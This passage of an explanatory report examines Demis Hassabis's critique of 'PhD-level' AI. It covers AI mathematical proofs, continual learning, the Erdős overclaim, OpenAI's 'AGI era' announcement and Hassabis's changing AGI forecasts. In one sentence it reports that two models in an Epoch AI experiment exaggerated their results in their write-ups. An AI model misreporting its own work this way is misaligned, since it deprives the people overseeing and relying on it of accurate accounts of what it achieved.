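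OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, is perhaps the clearest case of a strange new idea. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, said in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Hassabis had told Fridman that being able to explain an idea simply is part of intelligence, so by his standard the proof is very inventive but poorly explained.

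All four results answered questions that people had posed. So did Anthropic's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends a conjecture Bernhard Riemann made in 1859, and the two companies' proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. None of these results shows that a system can decide which question is worth asking, and Hassabis had said at Davos that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture was "much harder" than proving one.

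Whether these results satisfy Hassabis depends on which of his standards is applied. He told Fridman that "Move 37", a surprising move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was the kind of leap he was looking for. The new code in the Unique Games proof seems to be at least as big a leap. But his harder test was to invent Go, and proving a famous conjecture is more like playing Go brilliantly than inventing it. Burnell and colleagues do not list creativity as a separate faculty, partly because people disagree about how good a truly new idea is, so their framework wouldn't settle the question either.

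There is also evidence that the models' inventiveness in mathematics doesn't carry over easily to other research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. This is like a small Einstein test, with a known discovery hidden from the system. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models exaggerated their results in their write-ups.

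The two models are older than the one Khanna and his colleagues used, and one experiment on one method is limited evidence. Still, a mathematician's AI can check each step of a proof, whereas a researcher training models has to choose which expensive experiment to run and interpret ambiguous results. This difference makes Hassabis's demand for original ideas in several fields look reasonable.

### Learning after training

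Continual learning shows much less sign of change. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and using the model usually doesn't change them. A model can pick up a new rule during a conversation, but the rule is gone in the next one unless something outside the model has stored it. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues found that long-term memory storage was an especially serious weakness. Hassabis still listed continual learning as missing in January 2026, and in May Vinyals said that models could not yet learn from experience.

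Developers partly work around the problem by letting a system save notes and read them later. The notes can hold a customer's preferences or the mistakes made on an earlier task. They are less useful for skills, just as written instructions for riding a bicycle do not replace practice. Companies also release new models often, so knowledge eventually gets into the weights, but the developers decide what goes in.

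The Nature essay answers complaints about slow learning by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. This works as a defence of models that need huge amounts of training data, but it doesn't address models that can't keep learning after training.

How much of the gap the notes can close depends partly on what is tested. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and would count any method of learning. By that standard, a system that steadily improved at a job by keeping good notes would be learning, even if its weights never changed. They also say that existing tests of learning have large gaps, so it is hard to tell how close any current system is to learning as well as a person does.

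## Who answered Hassabis, and how have AGI claims changed since?

Most public responses to Hassabis in September 2025 came from journalists. No reply from Altman, OpenAI or xAI has been found, and neither Futurism nor Windows Central quoted one.

Futurism's response was the harshest. Tangermann, in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, treated the remark as confirming the rest of his headline, "OpenAI Is Lying About Having 'PhD Level' AI". He wrote that OpenAI had supported its claim with carefully selected benchmarks. He thought Google was in much the same position, because Gemini 2.5 still made things up and Google's AI still gave search users false information.

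Hassabis did not accuse anyone of lying, since he said nothing about whether his competitors believed their own claims. Altman may well have been sincere when he said that GPT-5 "feels like" an expert. The livestream claim that the model was an expert in anything is harder to defend, because GPT-5 matched or beat experts in only about half the cases, according to OpenAI's own launch post. The claim was an exaggeration that OpenAI could have caught by checking its own figures. To call it a lie, Tangermann would have needed evidence of what Altman thought, and he offered none.

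Tangermann also quoted Andreas Vlachos, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, who had told New Scientist earlier that year that companies train models to predict the next word but want them to reason. This objection is more pessimistic than Hassabis's, since it suggests that the whole approach is wrong. It has become much less convincing, because the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are hard to explain unless the models do something equivalent to reasoning.

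Windows Central wondered whether Hassabis had had "a change of heart" about AGI, because in May he had said it was on its way and that society was not ready for it. But he told the summit that he expected AGI in five to ten years, which is compatible with thinking that today's models fall well short. His point about badly phrased questions was that a true AGI would get the answer right however the user put the question, but Windows Central took it as a reminder that users need to write better prompts.

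### The competitor objection

Hassabis ran a company that competed with OpenAI for the same customers, and he stood to gain if people stopped believing OpenAI's advertising. That is a good reason not to take his word, but anyone with a free account could check his main evidence by asking a chatbot to count letters. Véliz, who was not selling a model, had doubted the PhD-level claim a month before Hassabis did. Hassabis's complaint about consistency also applied to his own company's model, Gemini.

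His position matters more for statements that outsiders could not check. On the same stage, Hassabis dismissed reports that progress in AI was slowing. "We're not seeing that internally," he said, according to Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis says calling AI PhD Intelligences is 'Nonsense'*. Readers had good reason to discount this at the time, because an executive trying to raise the value of his own products would say the same thing, but it turned out to be right.

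### What Altman had already conceded

Altman and Hassabis disagreed less than the coverage suggested. At the press briefing before GPT-5 came out, Altman said the model was not AGI, Semafor reported. In a longer version of his answer published by Windows Central, he called GPT-5 "clearly a model that is generally intelligent", but said that by most people's definition of AGI "we're still missing something quite important, or many things quite important". One major gap, he said, was that the model did not learn continuously from the new things it encountered once people were using it.

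Altman had named continual learning as a gap five weeks before Hassabis did. But Altman thought GPT-5 was generally intelligent, while Hassabis said that current models were "not in general capable". Altman was right if "general" means useful in many subjects. Hassabis meant that a system should have no glaring weaknesses, and the 2025 test results favour him by that standard.

Altman was also losing interest in the term AGI, telling CNBC in the week of the launch that it was "not a super useful term" (Sun, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance*). He expected AI to make breakthroughs in areas such as mathematics within two years, and those in mathematics came after about fifteen months.

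### The Erdős problems

Hassabis criticized OpenAI again in October 2025, this time in response to a specific claim. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at the company, had posted on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Weil also claimed progress on eleven more, The Decoder reported. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of these problems, many of which remain unsolved.

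Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a paper solving the problem. Hassabis wrote, "This is embarrassing." According to *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025), Weil's post disappeared and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologized. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had made a similar claim in a post that 100,000 people viewed. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote that Bubeck tried to backtrack the next day.

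Weil's claim is a clearer case of overclaiming than the PhD label because it was precise enough for one well-informed person to refute within hours, whereas nobody can refute "PhD-level expert in anything" without first deciding what it means. In both cases, GPT-5 had done something useful (Bloom said its literature searching was "already useful and impressive enough") and someone at OpenAI described it as something much bigger. The Weil episode is poor evidence about what AI could later do in mathematics, given what OpenAI's models proved a year later.

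### OpenAI announces "the AGI era"

In January 2026, Kahn wrote that Altman had said we were already starting to move past AGI towards "superintelligence", meaning AI smarter than all humans combined. By the end of summer, Altman was calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

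OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then used the term "AGI" to market GPT-6 Astra, a model released on 3 September 2026 that can work directly inside a user's software. In a demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

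Brockman heavily qualified his claim that AGI had arrived. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that its era had begun. He said people looking back in a couple of years might decide that AGI was created at about this time, and "I think it might be about this model". He left it "up to the reader" to judge whether Astra qualified, then gave his own opinion, "I think we're there".

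Reporters also asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. This used to matter legally because OpenAI's partnership agreement with Microsoft had a clause about AGI, which, according to Windows Central, it defined as a system capable of generating up to $100 billion in profit. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term, which Altman had just called it. He thought OpenAI was being flippant, and complained that AGI had supposedly arrived but his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport by itself.

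It is almost impossible to prove a claim wrong if each reader can decide privately whether it is true. Altman's 2025 statement was easier to test because he named something GPT-5 could not do, and anyone could look for it in the next model. Neither Fried nor Siegler reports Brockman saying that Astra keeps learning after its release. Brockman instead stressed how fast it could fill out forms and work through spreadsheets. That ability is relevant to the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is outperforming people at most paid work, but doing some office tasks quickly falls far short of meeting it.

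### Reactions to the announcement

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Brockman and wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so Huang has a business interest in endorsing its claims, just as a competitor has one in disputing them.

The academics interviewed by Information Age did not agree. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find simple tasks that Astra gets wrong but an eight-year-old can do. Hassabis had made almost the same argument the year before, with school maths as his example.

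The November results from Humanity's First Exam partly support Walsh. A newer version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the most consistent of those tested but still got some easy questions wrong. However, nobody gave the questions to eight-year-olds, and Google DeepMind had to build a special test to find these failures, whereas in 2025 people were finding them by accident.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions of AGI. She argued that the charter's criterion, economically valuable work, depends on what societies choose to pay for and leaves out things like care and ethical judgement. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with what tools. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But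 that premise only implies that nobody can show whether Astra is AGI.

Brockman had also pointed to Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark for comparing AI with people, and posted that the test was "now saturated". The foundation saw "meaningful progress towards generalisation" but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Walsh said the test measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of intelligence. A strong score is still relevant to Hassabis's criticism, because coping with the unfamiliar is much of what he meant by consistency.

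### Hassabis's forecasts

Hassabis has changed his forecast for AGI several times, in both directions. The sources for 2026 vary in quality. McDowell (2026) published a full transcript of his conversation at Stanford's business school. For an April interview, this report relies on a summary by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala reports what Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal in October.

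| Date | Where | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | An interview | "Probably three to five years away" | 2028–2030 |
| September 2025 | All-In Summit (Windows Central) | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Davos (Kahn) | "Nowhere near" it yet; a 50% chance within the decade; five to ten years | 2031–2036 for the last |
| April 2026 | An interview (澎湃新闻) | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
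| June 2026 (published) | Stanford (McDowell) | About 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | The Wall Street Journal (Kanchwala) | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis's forecast moved later during 2025, so Windows Central was partly right to describe a "change of heart", though its article did not mention his January figure. The forecast then quickly moved earlier, with the latest year in his range going from 2036 to 2029 in the nine months after Davos. His current dates are close to the ones he gave in January 2025.

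Some reports describe Hassabis's AGI forecasts as shortening more steadily than they did. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, writes that his forecast went from five to ten years, to three to five at the start of 2026, and then to two or three. But at Davos in January 2026 he was still saying five to ten. 澎湃新闻 quotes him as saying "three to five years" at Stanford, but those words are not in the transcript, although "2030 plus or minus a year" means about the same thing. Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about the earlier figures.

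At Stanford, Hassabis explained the change by saying that AI agents had become "genuinely useful" in people's work that year and that several things he had expected to take longer had already arrived. His company was making similar statements by September, when it launched an institute to study the consequences of AGI and said that AGI was close, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

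In August 2025, Altman and Hassabis agreed that AGI had not arrived. A year later, Brockman thought it had. Hassabis had become much more optimistic, but he thought AGI was still two or three years away.

### What Hassabis still criticizes

Hassabis has kept most of his criticism from 2025. In the Wall Street Journal interview, he still said that AGI, unlike today's models, would think consistently and come up with original ideas, and he stressed the word "general", according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026). 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) also mentions technical limits that Google DeepMind has yet to overcome. He gave his most detailed 2026 list of the abilities models lack at Davos: continual learning, learning from only a few examples, better long-term memory, and better reasoning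 and planning.

He still uses the Einstein test, but its details have changed. The earlier task was to find special relativity with the science of 1901. In the version Kanchwala describes, the system is trained only on text containing the science of 1911 and has to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. That text would contain some of the most important clues, because by 1911 physicists had special relativity and Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

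Hassabis has also continued to criticize how other AI leaders talk. At Stanford he said that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that the public might be detecting "ulterior motives" such as raising money. This was closer to Futurism's accusation than anything he had said about PhD intelligences, although he was speaking about AI's effects on society and named nobody. He also said there was "huge uncertainty" about what would happen. That is hard to reconcile with a range as narrow as two to three years, particularly since his range in January was five to ten years. Separate forecasts for continual learning, long-term memory and original ideas would be easier to check, and would show which of them he now expects to arrive sooner.
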